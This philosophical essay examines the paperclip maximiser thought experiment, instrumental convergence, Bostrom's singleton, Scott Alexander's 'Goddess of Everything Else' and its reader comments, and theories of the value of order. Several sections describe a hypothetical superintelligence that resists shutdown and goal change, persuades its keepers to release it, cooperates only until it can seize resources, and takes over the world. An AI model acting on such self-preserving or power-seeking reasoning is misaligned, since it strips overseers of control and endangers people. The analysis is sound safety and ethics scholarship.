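# The paperclip maximiser and whether the future's value depends on human values or on order of any kind

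## The paperclip maximiser, the singleton and the goddess story

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine, far more intelligent than any person, whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Since 2003 writers on artificial intelligence have used the example to argue that great intelligence does not bring good aims with it. The example also bears on what makes a future worth having. A paperclip maximiser that ruled the universe would end all war and put every atom to a single use. A benevolent world government would also end war, and might organise matter on a vast scale. Anyone who values the future for its peace and order has to explain why the government is better than the machine. They could reply that people care about other things, but they would then have to explain why human cares should weigh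 so heavily.

### Bostrom's thought experiment

The best-known version comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. This definition excludes a chess computer, which excels at only one thing, and the scientific community, which is not integrated enough to count as one intellect.

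Bostrom first mentioned paperclips in a list of ways a superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, one of which is that its motives need not resemble ours. He gave two examples. The first is a machine whose top goal is to serve humanity and that has no wish to rebel. The second is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and that would resist any attempt to change that goal. The paperclips stand in for any arbitrary goal.

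Later in the paper, in a passage about friendliness, Bostrom explains why it would fight. Suppose an agent whose top goal is X considers turning itself into an agent that wants Y. It can only judge the change by its current goal, and a future self that wants Y will do less for X, so a rational agent will not make the change. Bostrom meant this as reassurance, since a machine that starts out friendly would have no reason to rid itself of its friendliness. But by the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal of making paperclips, however much it learned about people or ethics. He limited the argument to agents with one clearly identified top goal. It need not hold for human beings, who have competing drives that shift with their circumstances and may have no top goal at all.

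The machine would also have the means to resist. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, and that it could kill other agents, persuade them to behave differently or block their interference. Locking it in an isolated computer with only a text screen might not help, because it might talk its keepers into letting it out.

Bostrom returns to paperclips when he discusses what could go wrong. In his example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goal system. The machine's top goal turns out to be making paperclips, and it converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted in order to answer it, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the maximiser does not hate you, but you are made of atoms that it can use.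 Bostrom also describes two subtler failures: a machine that serves only the people who built it, and a false utopia, which we might now judge desirable but which has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

### Why most goals recommend the same first steps

Bostrom's 2003 paper gives few of the steps between the maximiser's goal and its conversion of the planet. An older version of the wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, describes some of them. A maximiser of roughly human ability might begin by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them, or setting up a small factory to make them. It would then improve its own intelligence because this would help it make more paperclips, though it places no value on intelligence itself.

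The general argument owes much to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who argued that even a chess-playing robot, unless designed with special care, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) argues for the first of these claims by saying that a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this argument, and that some adult audiences shouted it down. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the reasoning to money, which would buy the robot chess books and tutors, and to copies of itself, which it would spread widely so that losing any one mattered less.

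The same argument applies to goals other than chess. An agent that ranks its options by how many paperclips it expects to result will prefer to keep running rather than be switched off, if nobody else is going to make paperclips as efficiently. An agent whose goal was to produce mathematical proofs or cure patients would have the same preference. The paperclip agent will also prefer having steel to having none, and more computing power to less. An agent can have these preferences without a survival instinct or greed, as long as its continued activity serves its goal.

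Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the pattern its usual name, instrumental convergence, which means that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those help with nearly any goal. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A test published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, counts a sub-goal as convergent if it is likely to raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, whatever these are, across a wide range of environments. Self-preservation and keeping one's goals intact come first on the list, usually followed by self-improvement and acquiring resources.

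Philosophers dispute how far the convergence extends. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis on an agent whose basic desires are drawn at random. The biases he derived include one towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had conjectured, one towards keeping one's present desires. His results support only some of the goals usually listed as convergent. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the danger from AI seriously, still considers a strong convergence on harmful power-seeking one of the weaker parts of the case for that danger. He points out that an agent has little to gain from conquest if a modest share of resources nearly satisfies its wants, and that an agent that cares only about the next year has no use for power after that.

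These are good reasons to doubt that most artificial agents would behave like the paperclip maximiser, but they are weaker objections to the thought experiment itself. Its agent wants as many paperclips as possible, with no limit on time or number, so it always benefits from more matter.

### The origin of the idea and its two lessons

Nobody has established who first thought of the paperclip maximiser. On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, about a hostile AI that was nothing but "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned it in passing and didn't present it as a new idea. Bostrom gave his paper at a conference in Germany that summer and had presumably written it some time before. The paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody with the paperclip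 example. Yudkowsky believes he described the scenario in a still earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. LessWrong's entry first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, then Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

By February 2004 people on a second mailing list, SL4, were arguing over the details. Yudkowsky (2004) had claimed that a machine whose goal was to turn everything into paperclips could learn all it needed without that goal changing. Keith Henson replied that once the machine thought about what paperclips are for, it might switch to plastic, start making report covers, or give up on paper and make magnetic media. Henson was describing an agent whose final goal is to keep documents together. The paperclip maximiser has no purpose beyond making paperclips, so learning what people use them for would give it no reason to make anything else.

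Readers have drawn two lessons from the example, which differ over where the machine's goal comes from. In Bostrom's telling, the programmers blunder in designing the goal system, and many readers have pictured a factory owner who tells a machine to make paperclips and gets far more than he wanted. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure, because people gave the system the wrong goal. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which the designers aim at some other goal, perhaps a good one, but the processes inside the AI settle on a goal that looks random to humans. In his version, that goal happens to be making tiny molecular shapes rather like paperclips, which is why the editors renamed the entry after squiggles.

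The difference matters a great deal to an engineer, because more careful instructions might prevent the first failure but would do nothing about a goal that nobody chose. It matters much less to the question of what the resulting future is worth, since both accounts end with the same converted galaxies. Because paperclips are useful, a reader might suppose that a universe of them serves some human purpose taken too far. The squiggle version removes that distraction, since molecular squiggles have never served a human purpose.

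### The singleton as a cure for competition

A machine that can prevent every challenge to its plans is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

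The concept of a singleton is deliberately broad. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a moral code that everyone follows because its followers favour one another and so people benefit from joining. A singleton may contain many different people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and it might do so little that they hardly notice it. It may also contain nobody. LessWrong's *Singleton* adds that a singleton need not support a civilisation and may destroy civilisation on coming to power. A humanitarian singleton, which governs for the good of people, is therefore one kind among many, and a victorious paperclip maximiser is another.

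Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view but everyone ends up worse off. This is the main reason for wanting a singleton. Bostrom gave as examples arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war, and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the colonists are competing for. A singleton could also prevent a small group from using a technological lead to seize nearly everything, and could steer evolution away from paths on which competition eliminates whatever makes life good. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, citing the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies.

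The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) made the same case much more passionately in *Meditations on Moloch*. He names the destructive logic of competition after Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, and takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In one of his examples, rats live on an island full of food. At first they have leisure and make art, but they breed until the island can feed no more of them. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and fewer of its members starve. After some generations no rat makes art, even if none of them dislikes it, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

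Alexander called such cases multipolar traps. Competitors are all trying to get more of one thing, and they can do so by giving up something else of value. Those who make the trade win, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up roughly where they started relative to the others, but the value is gone. He thought four things had so far kept human societies from losing everything of value this way: spare resources, physical limits on how hard anyone can drive people, the need of firms and politicians to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expected technology to wear away the first three. For example, machines can work without sleep, and a firm that needs no workers has no need to treat them well.

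That leaves coordination, and Alexander saw only one form of it that would last at the largest scale, a "Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". Carlsmith reads this Gardener as Bostrom's singleton. It needs both enough power to end competition permanently and the right values. A superintelligence that makes paperclips would have all of that power but not the values, and Alexander treated it as the worst trap of all, one that catches the universe.

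The remedy has obvious dangers, and its advocates admit them. Bostrom wrote that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run country loses ground to its neighbours, its people can leave, and its reformers can look abroad for a model, but a bad singleton has no outside rivals, refuges or models. Alexander granted that perfect coordination under one ruler risks another Stalin, and Carlsmith observes that Alexander seems willing to run that risk by the end of his essay. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Alexander in *Earth*, went further and argued that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust remedy for rot in large systems. He added that central rulers might stop civilisation from spreading to distant places that would be hard to control. Hanson's argument about rot applies more strongly to a human government than to a machine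 that can guard its goals and repair itself, but nobody has observed either kind of singleton, so history offers no direct test.

### The Goddess of Everything Else

Alexander's 2015 short story *The Goddess of Everything Else* returns to the contest between competition and everything it destroys. It opens by reversing the old idea that only good can create. In the story, evil creates, and good works by changing what evil has made.

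The Goddess of Cancer gives only one order: kill, consume, multiply, conquer. At her word, the tidepools fill with single-celled creatures at war with one another. The Goddess of Everything Else sings to them of flowers, tigers and dolphins. They long for what she describes, but answer that they belong to the Goddess of Cancer and have no goals beyond her order. The Goddess of Everything Else tells them that they can obey it and still come to serve her, if they pursue multiplication with devotion. The cells then join into bodies, one becoming an eye and another a neuron. The bodies reach new islands and outbreed the cells that stayed in the swamp.

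The same exchange then repeats on larger and larger scales. She sings to the animals of beehives, friendship and family, and they form packs, hives, flocks and villages. She sings to the warring human tribes of science, music and alabaster cities, and promises their chieftains that the more they pursue this vision, the richer they will become. The tribes grow into civilisations that trade and build together.

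After each of these steps the Goddess of Cancer strikes back. With her left hand she turns members of a group against the group, so cells become tumours, wolves and lions cheat their packs and prides, and citizens start riots and civil wars. With her right hand she turns groups against each other, and beasts devour beasts, tribes massacre tribes and nations launch missiles. She does terrible damage, but each time enough cooperation survives for the next step.

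On her fourth visit, the Goddess of Everything Else sings to children about a galaxy full of consciousness, where bodies and brains are free of Darwinian limits and billions of beings, all different, live under the rule of wholly benevolent angels. The people reply, as before, that their nature binds them. She answers that she has chipped that nature away over the generations and none of it remains. Until then, every gain had come through the four words, because those who cooperated also multiplied and conquered. Now she tells them to go and do everything else. They leave Earth, spread across countless stars and live contentedly, and she beckons them on to stranger things.

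## The objection that both futures serve order equally well

Several hundred comments follow *The Goddess of Everything Else* on Alexander's blog. In one of them a reader who signed as Alphaceph called the story beautiful but thought its truth did not yet match its beauty. Alphaceph renamed its heroine the goddess of organisation and complained that "a paperclip maximizer is fighting for her just as much as a humanitarian singleton". The comment is a few sentences long. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

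1. The goddess favours organised, coordinated systems over conflict and disorder, and favours nothing else.
2. A paperclip singleton and a humanitarian singleton would each end conflict and organise all the matter they could reach.
3. So the goddess has no reason to prefer one to the other.

The conclusion holds only if the goddess favours nothing but order, a condition Alphaceph did not state. A goddess who also loved children would easily choose the humanitarian future. The argument also assumes that the two singletons organise matter equally well, which favours the humanitarian one. Unlike a machine with one goal, a government that exists for people's good has to put up with strikes, divorces and changes of mind. If the goddess wants as much organisation as possible, she may well choose the paperclips, depending on how she measures organisation.

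Many people hope for something like what this goddess stands for. They see that cooperation has grown from single cells to cities, and they expect the future to be good because the trend will continue. If the argument is sound, the trend could continue to its end and leave nobody alive. These people must then either count the paperclip future as a success or explain what they were hoping for besides organisation. Alphaceph gave such an explanation, arguing that the story leaves out human value, the particular desires that Yudkowsky calls godshatter.

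If the objection is right, organisation isn't what makes the humanitarian future better, but that gives us no reason to think better of paperclips. How serious the objection is depends on what the goddess stands for, and the story supports more than one interpretation.

### If she stands for order

Alphaceph's reading fits most of the plot, because each of the goddess's first three victories produces an organisation larger than the last. If she cares only about producing larger organisations, the first premise is true by definition, and the only way to resist the conclusion is to dispute the second premise.

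Another reader, Mengsk, followed the same trend and disliked where it led. Mengsk thought that people who became ever better at working together would turn into something like cells in a larger body, and compared them to the Borg, fictional cyborgs from *Star Trek* who share one collective mind. A commenter, Aegeus, answered that the world already works this way. Aegeus writes a tiny part of a giant piece of software for organisations too large to understand, and can still do something individual and artistic after work. In reply to a similar objection, Mengsk said that the Borg are frightening because they are single-minded, and that they could have different gadgets and tasks and still have no aspirations of their own.

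A paperclip singleton would have the same defect. Its mines, furnaces, laboratories and star-probes might differ as much as an eye and a liver do, but all would exist for the sake of paperclips. Anyone who recoils from that is judging the future by something other than how well its parts fit together. Philosophers who have held that order is valuable in itself would need to explain why this case should not trouble them.

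The story's ending fits this reading less well. If the goddess wanted only organisation, she would have had no reason to stop at a planet full of cooperating nations and tell its people to go and do everything else.

### If she stands for cooperation that pays

Until that last speech, the goddess wins only by helping creatures obey the Goddess of Cancer, and some readers concluded that she has no power of her own. Sam Rosen wrote that nobody tricks Cancer. Creatures ask whether they may kill, consume, multiply and conquer at a higher level, and Cancer says yes. Devin Helton credited competition with friendship, religion and art because it forces groups to hold together. He expected any group free of that pressure to squabble and decay until a more united one conquered it. The commenter LCL replied that this was the point of the story. In LCL's reading, creatures have always obeyed Cancer's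 command, and this has driven cooperation so far that people may soon be able to choose a different command. LCL thought this made the goddess Cancer's daughter rather than her sister.

If she favours cooperation of this kind, the second premise looks weaker. Cooperation takes at least two parties with aims of their own. A reader called blacktrance insisted that cooperation in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, also has to leave everyone involved better off. A maximiser that takes humanity apart for its atoms has cooperated with nobody. Its factories work together, but only as parts of one agent. People in a humanitarian singleton would trade, marry and play chess because each of them gains from it, so a goddess of mutual gain could prefer that future.

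However, cooperation is useful to an agent only while the other side has something to offer or can retaliate. A young paperclip maximiser might deal honestly with its steel supplier for years, then stop once it could just take the steel. That would be consistent with a rule of cooperating when it is useful, and may even follow from the rule. Matthew O similarly argued that each wider circle of cooperation punishes its own parasites and exists to beat whoever remains outside. He attributed the charity of the past two hundred years to fossil fuels, which he compared to a dish of sugar that lets bacteria be generous.

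A commenter called TD concluded, "A process which ends competition is really just a process for winning competitions." On TD's account, people unite with those most like them against those least like them, and peace arrives when nobody different is left. If that is right, both singletons reach power in the same way, and the goddess cannot distinguish them by their histories. TD probably overstates this. The villages in the story unite for protection, which fits the account, but also for trade, which works best between people who have different things to sell. A federation that grew by treaty would still include its former rivals, with their languages and votes.

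A singleton also removes the rivals whose presence made cooperation advantageous. The commenter James D. Miller asked whether the happy ending requires the second law of thermodynamics to fail. Because usable energy runs down, he expected selection to favour whoever is best at taking it from others. Someone replied that the purpose of a singleton is to end selection, and Miller said he had not read the goddess as one. If no singleton governs the people who leave Earth, Miller's worry stands, and the old war could resume among them. If a singleton does govern them, the goddess can no longer win anyone over by promising that cooperation will help them multiply, and the outcome depends on the singleton's goals.

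JenniferRM offered a more hopeful account of the same process, suggesting that the goddess in the early scenes is autocatalysis, a reaction whose products speed it up, combined with plenty of games that both sides can win. Taken literally, the story then implies that utopia has always been part of what JenniferRM called the "game theory of the universe".

JenniferRM thought this mattered for the design of AI because of an early idea of Yudkowsky's. He had hoped to build a machine that would judge its own goals by tracing what had caused them. The trace would lead from the machine's goals to its programmers, and from their desires to evolution, which Yudkowsky came to regard as a blind and pointless process. A machine that took its purpose from evolution might fill the universe with copies of human DNA. His later plan, coherent extrapolated volition, stops the trace at human beings and tells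 the machine to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. JenniferRM argued that if Alexander's myth is more accurate, a machine that traced its goals all the way back might do no such harm. It would find a process that keeps building new layers of cooperation, and it might build the next one.

JenniferRM was not sure that either myth was true, and recalled Yudkowsky's warning that people who expect the universe to be fair make gross errors in planning. The warning applies here because the advances in the story all depend on creatures that gain from having partners, so they are poor evidence about what a superintelligence with no need of partners would do. A forecast that the universe tends towards utopia might also make a paperclip singleton seem less likely, but it would not give the goddess a reason to dislike one that came about.

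### If she stands for plurality

In her last song, the Goddess of Everything Else describes billions of beings, "every one different", whereas her rival gives the same four-word order to every cell, beast and president she meets. Perhaps the Goddess wants many kinds of thing to exist, and promoted organisation because bodies, reefs and cities have room for more of them than a swamp where every creature has the same hunger.

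On this reading, the paperclip maximiser resembles the Goddess of Cancer in having a single command. To carry it out, the machine would kill whatever might stop it, consume matter, multiply its factories and conquer the space around them. In Sam Rosen's retelling, the God of Cancer finally explains that multiplying was his only final goal and the rest was a means to it. For the maximiser, killing, consuming, multiplying and conquering are all means to making paperclips. Another reader of *The Goddess of Everything Else* imagined a singleton that had heard only the Goddess of Cancer's songs and set about making paperclips.

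Unlike Cancer's creatures, which fight because each is trying to multiply itself, the maximiser's copies all want the same paperclips, so they have nothing to fight over. The maximiser's future would be as monotonous as Cancer's, but peaceful. The second premise can therefore be true and the conclusion still fail, because a goddess of plurality never cared about peace and organisation for their own sake. She has reason to prefer the humanitarian singleton, provided that it lets people differ.

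Readers found two difficulties in this. The first is that her name, "Everything Else", can mean either anything apart from Cancer's four words or all the other things together. A universe of paperclips fits the first, looser sense. Eli read the name that way and thought Alexander had the contrast backwards. Eli contrasted the very precise things that people want with a thousand Chaos Gods (a term borrowed from the war game Warhammer), and argued that a civilisation that strikes out at random away from evolution will only end up serving one of those gods. The stricter sense answers Eli's point about paperclips but raises the second difficulty.

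Some readers wondered whether the goddess was Elua, the gentle god of human things whom Alexander had set against Moloch in an earlier essay. The commenter Royal Night Guard objected that she is the goddess of everything that is not cancer, which is different from what people want. People have no use for most possible arrangements of matter, and they do want some of what Cancer offers, such as children, victories and dinner. If Elua is the child of both goddesses, as Royal Night Guard suggested he might be, then someone who sides with plurality is not siding with humanity.

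The preference for plurality therefore needs its own defence, which is hard to give. The maximiser can't be bad merely because it has only one command, since a benevolent singleton might also have only one. Carlsmith notes in *Being nicer than Clippy* that Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser looks a lot like a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of happiness. Each would fill the universe with a single highly refined pattern, whether paperclips or whatever kind of mind holds the most happiness for its size. Someone who values plurality would object to both for the same reason. Many people will agree, but a utilitarian will ask why a happy universe should be worse for being uniform.

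Conversely, a singleton could follow a single command to make as many different things as possible, and the results might be dreadful, because different diseases and different tortures would all count. It could also make billions of paperclips that differ in length by a few atoms. The goddess would surely say that she didn't mean this kind of difference, but then she needs a way of telling which differences count. The obvious way is to ask which of them matter to somebody. That is reasonable, but it makes variety good because various people want various things, and the goddess of plurality is then relying on what they want to decide which differences count.

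Alexander's text does something similar. The beings in the last song live under angels who are wholly benevolent, a phrase that one reader, Hackworth, found a bit troubling and thought might refer to benevolent AI. Benevolence is neither order nor variety. The earlier songs are also full of things that people happen to love, such as dolphins, friendship, music, and cities where nobody goes hungry, and they don't praise tapeworms. If the goddess stands for whatever people care about, the first premise is false and she would reject the paperclips. But appealing to her would then add nothing to appealing to human values, which Alphaceph said the story had left out.

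### Whether any singleton could hold together

The second premise assumes that a singleton can last, which an essay in the magazine Palladium denies. The essay reconstructs Bostrom's hypothesis as combining a machine that repeatedly improves itself with a tendency for advanced technology to concentrate power. It argues that even if both existed, a singleton would be impossible, because no mind or government can unify itself completely. In its account, people and states become more unified when they face outside resistance and lose that unity once the resistance ends, and a singleton would face no outside resistance.

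Part of the argument is that any value comes with assumptions about the world, and an agent that succeeds in changing the world undermines those assumptions. The essay's example is American liberty, which was a clear enough idea in the eighteenth century but is far more confused now, partly because it succeeded. People cope by letting their values shift, but a machine that is supposed to keep one set of values forever cannot do that.

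Another part of the argument concerns the departments that any large agent must create. Suppose a ruling superintelligence can't work out by thought alone whether to build with something like heavy industry or with tiny self-copying machines. It may have to construct both systems and compare them. Each would then need space and resources, and each would get in the other's way. Armies, spy agencies and powerful cities quarrel like this now, even when they agree about ultimate values. The Palladium essay concludes that "taking over the world is fatal" because, with no common enemy to restrain them, the departments will compete and occasionally go to war, and every commitment that doesn't help somebody survive will be lost.

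The last part is mathematical. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, had hoped to design agents that could prove to one another that they would cooperate. Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if a machine can list the axioms and they are strong enough for arithmetic. An agent that trusts only proofs therefore cannot prove in general that a successor reasoning from the same axioms will never go wrong. The essay takes the failure of this research as a sign that the obstacle is fundamental.

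These arguments are not equally strong. The mathematical one rules out certainty, but a singleton could manage without certainty, as every other agent does. In one simple case, the mathematics even helps to establish cooperation. Two copies of a program are each written to cooperate if they can find a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement. So the proof exists, and given enough time to search, both programs cooperate. This does not show that a government of the galaxy would be stable, but it does show that theorems about the limits of proof do not necessarily rule out agreement.

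The argument about departments relies heavily on human examples. Officials fight for their budgets partly because they have careers, whereas a paperclip factory that cared only about the total number of paperclips, wherever they were made, would give up its steel to a better factory. The two might still disagree about which was better. The more serious danger is that over a very long time copying errors would produce some factories that preferred their own growth, and these would spread. Cancer arises in bodies in the same way, and a commenter called Machine Interface observed that defectors turn up at every level of the body, as rogue genes, surplus chromosomes and tumours, while cooperation mostly holds for long enough to allow reproduction. A singleton would have to do better than a body because it needs to last much longer, but it could also inspect and repair itself in ways that no body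 can. Neither the essay nor its opponents have an example of such an agent.

The argument about shifting values is the most interesting here because it applies more strongly to the singleton that serves the good of people than to the one that makes paperclips. The good of people depends on what people are, and advanced technology might change that beyond recognition. What counts as a paperclip could also become unclear, but it depends far less on history and custom. If only one of the two singletons could keep its purpose, it would more likely be the wrong one, the paperclip maximiser.

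If Palladium is right after all, the second premise is false, because neither singleton would end conflict permanently. Alphaceph's objection would then matter less in practice, since nobody would ever have to choose between two permanent empires. But this gives the goddess no reason to prefer the humanitarian singleton, because both would break up into the same struggle and lose their original aims. The objection also applies to temporary regimes. A machine that made paperclips in perfect peace for a million years before it collapsed would have served order as well as a kind government that lasted as long, and most people would still think the kind government far better.

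The essay's own source of hope has a similar weakness. The essay predicts endless competition among new forms of life, and says that human beings will die out if artificial general intelligence works. It asks readers to trust that the process that made them is good, and that the future will inherit whatever was valuable in them. The author admits that this is theology and a leap of faith. This faith replaces trust in the goddess of organisation with trust in whatever wins the struggle, which is much closer to trusting the Goddess of Cancer, and it gives no reason why the winners should care about anything people value.

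## The view that order is valuable in itself

Some philosophers have held that order makes the world better even when nobody benefits from it. Most people's reactions lend this view some support. They would think it a pity if a rockfall crushed a cave of crystals that nobody had ever seen, but would not mind if it crushed a heap of gravel. If those reactions are sound, the order a paperclip maximiser creates may have some value. How much depends on the kind of order, and most philosophers who praise order want more than a regular arrangement of parts.

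### Beauty that nobody sees

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore gave the most direct argument for this view in "Hedonism", the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He was answering Henry Sidgwick, who had written that no one would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. He stipulated that nobody had ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could achieve nothing greater.

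Moore granted that the case was extreme, that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it, and that in any real choice some greater good would come before beauty. But if the beautiful world is better at all, Sidgwick was wrong to confine ultimate goods to human existence.

Moore's account of intrinsic value suits a defender of order because it makes the producer irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on properties it has apart from its relations to other things. He tested for such value by asking whether a universe that contained only that thing would be good. A mountain range carved by a machine would get the same result as an identical range carved by rivers. So if the order in a universe of paperclips has value, it keeps that value even if its maker cared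 for nobody. Moore could have deplored the killing that made room for the paperclips and still counted their order as a small good.

Moore may not have found the paperclips beautiful. The beautiful world he imagined contains different things that suit one another, whereas nothing clashes in a lattice of steel loops only because the loops are identical. He might have ranked the lattice slightly above the same mass of dust. He would not have ranked it near a world with people in it, because by *The Ideal*, the final chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he had almost given up the value of unseen beauty. He called it "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty, and named personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things as by far the greatest goods. In *Ethics* (1912) he went further and held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness.

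Moore also explained what a spectator adds. His principle of organic unities states that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of how this applies to beauty, *a* is the value of admiring something beautiful, whether or not it exists, and *b* is the value of the beautiful thing alone, which is little or nothing. When someone admires a beautiful thing that exists and causes the admiration, the whole has a much larger additional value *c*, so the total is *a* + *b* + *c*. An unseen world has only *b*, and a universe of paperclips has at most *b*. The maximiser would know that its paperclips existed, but Moore required an emotion that suits really beautiful qualities, and wanting more paperclips is not such an emotion. He also thought that admiring ugly qualities usually makes things worse.

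A follower of Sidgwick has another reason to distrust Moore's comparison of the two worlds. Readers can compare them only by picturing them, and someone who pictures a sunset is already enjoying it a little. The preference for the beautiful world may come partly from that enjoyment, even though Moore told his readers to leave all spectators out. He could have replied that we often judge events we won't be there to see, such as disasters after our deaths. That reply is fair, but those disasters, unlike anything in Moore's two worlds, would happen to somebody.

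### Variety and order together

In section 58 of the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz claimed that the actual world combines as much variety as possible with the greatest possible order, and that this yields the greatest possible perfection. By perfection he meant an amount of reality. In *True Piety*, he defined the most perfect being as the one with as many qualities and powers as a single subject can have at once. By that standard, order with little variety has little value, since another copy of the same object adds no new quality to the world.

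Leibniz thought that order makes variety possible rather than limiting it. He believed that everything consists of monads, simple substances rather like minds, each of which represents the whole universe from its own position. One town can look like several when people see it from different sides. In the same way, there are infinitely many views of a single universe, and this is possible because the universe is ordered so that every part corresponds to every other.

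As a rule for comparing futures, section 58 counts heavily against a future full of paperclips, which would be highly regular but have almost no variety. A humanitarian singleton could produce more variety, since it could have paperclip factories along with everything else.

The rest of Leibniz's philosophy makes this verdict less secure. He thought that nothing in the universe is sterile or dead, and compared every portion of matter to a garden full of plants or a pond full of fish, in which each drop of moisture is another such garden or pond. On that view a paperclip is full of life too, and the machine destroys less variety than it seems to. Leibniz also held that God always chooses the best possible universe. If a paperclip maximiser won, its victory would be part of that universe, and a horrified Leibnizian would have to trust that a fuller understanding would show why. Someone who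 admires section 58 can avoid both difficulties by rejecting Leibniz's claims about monads and God.

Leibniz himself thought the value of order depended on who was there to understand it. He held that minds, unlike other monads, can know the system of the universe and so enter into a kind of society with God. He also thought that God would have no glory if no mind admired his greatness. In a universe of paperclips, only the maximiser could be a member of that society besides God.

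Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) offers a related modern idea that needs no God. Reason's review, *Explaining Nozick* (1982), presents it as the notion of value as degree of organic unity. For Nozick, value consists in organic unity, whereas Moore's similarly named principle concerns how values add up. A thing has more organic unity if its material is more diverse but held together just as tightly, or if it is equally diverse but held together more tightly. The contents of a skip are diverse but have no unity, and a block of pure iron has unity but little diversity.

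The best argument for the theory is that one property seems to lie behind judgements of value in art, science and biology. A good painting brings many colours and shapes under one design, and a good scientific theory brings many unlike facts under a few laws. A dog coordinates far more kinds of tissue and behaviour than a sponge does, and most people think it is worth more. *Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy* applies the same property to ecosystems and species, whose value is hard to explain in terms of anyone's happiness.

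A finished universe of paperclips scores low on Nozick's theory, because it has hardly any diversity to unify. But the maximiser could score higher than a human society during the millions of years when it is still at work, because its varied mines, laboratories and probes all serve one end. A human society has more diversity but much less unity. Suppose organic unity is tightness of unity multiplied by diversity, with each given an invented score out of ten. An industry with 9 for tightness and 5 for diversity scores 45, while a society with 4 and 9 scores 36. If the industry's diversity is only 3, its score falls to 27, below the society's. Nozick's definition doesn't fix these scores, so it doesn't settle which of the two ranks higher.

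An admirer of Nozick could answer that we should not give a society a single score. It contains friendships, symphonies, careers and whole lives, each of them a unity, and their total value over billions of people might far exceed the industry's. I think this is the right place to look for a society's value, but the industry's refineries are also tightly organised wholes. We need a reason unrelated to organisation to count the friendship and leave out the refinery.

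In *Value Theory* (2014), Thomas Hurka grants that a theory should unify values where it can, but he sees no reason why the facts about value should be austere and finds it hard to believe that all values reduce to one. Moore argued similarly in 1912 that, whatever single good someone proposes as the measure of value, we can improve a whole that contains it by adding something else instead of more of the same. Pain is an obvious difficulty for any theory based on organisation alone, since agony remains bad however well it fits into a larger pattern.

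If Hurka and Moore are right, order can still be one good among many. A pluralist can accept that the paperclips' order has some value and object that a future of paperclips has no love, knowledge or pleasure. But the pluralist is then judging the future mostly by goods other than order, and Alphaceph's objection was aimed at people who hoped only for organisation.

### Respect for every piece of information

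Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, starts from individual things, whereas most defenders of order value large, impressive wholes. He argues that being, understood as information, is more fundamental than life and pain, and that every information entity, including a person, a tree, a painting or a computer file, has at least a minimal moral claim. He calls the whole environment of these entities the infosphere, and uses "entropy" to mean their destruction or impoverishment, which differs from the word's meaning in physics. In his view, damage to any of them is a prima facie evil, meaning that it is bad unless a weightier reason justifies it.

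*Entropy-based Information Ethics* lists four laws, numbered from zero. The first three are that we ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere, that we ought to prevent it, and that we ought to remove it. The last is that we ought to promote the welfare of information by increasing its quantity, quality and variety. Brey (2008) describes the result as a duty of stewardship towards the infosphere as a whole.

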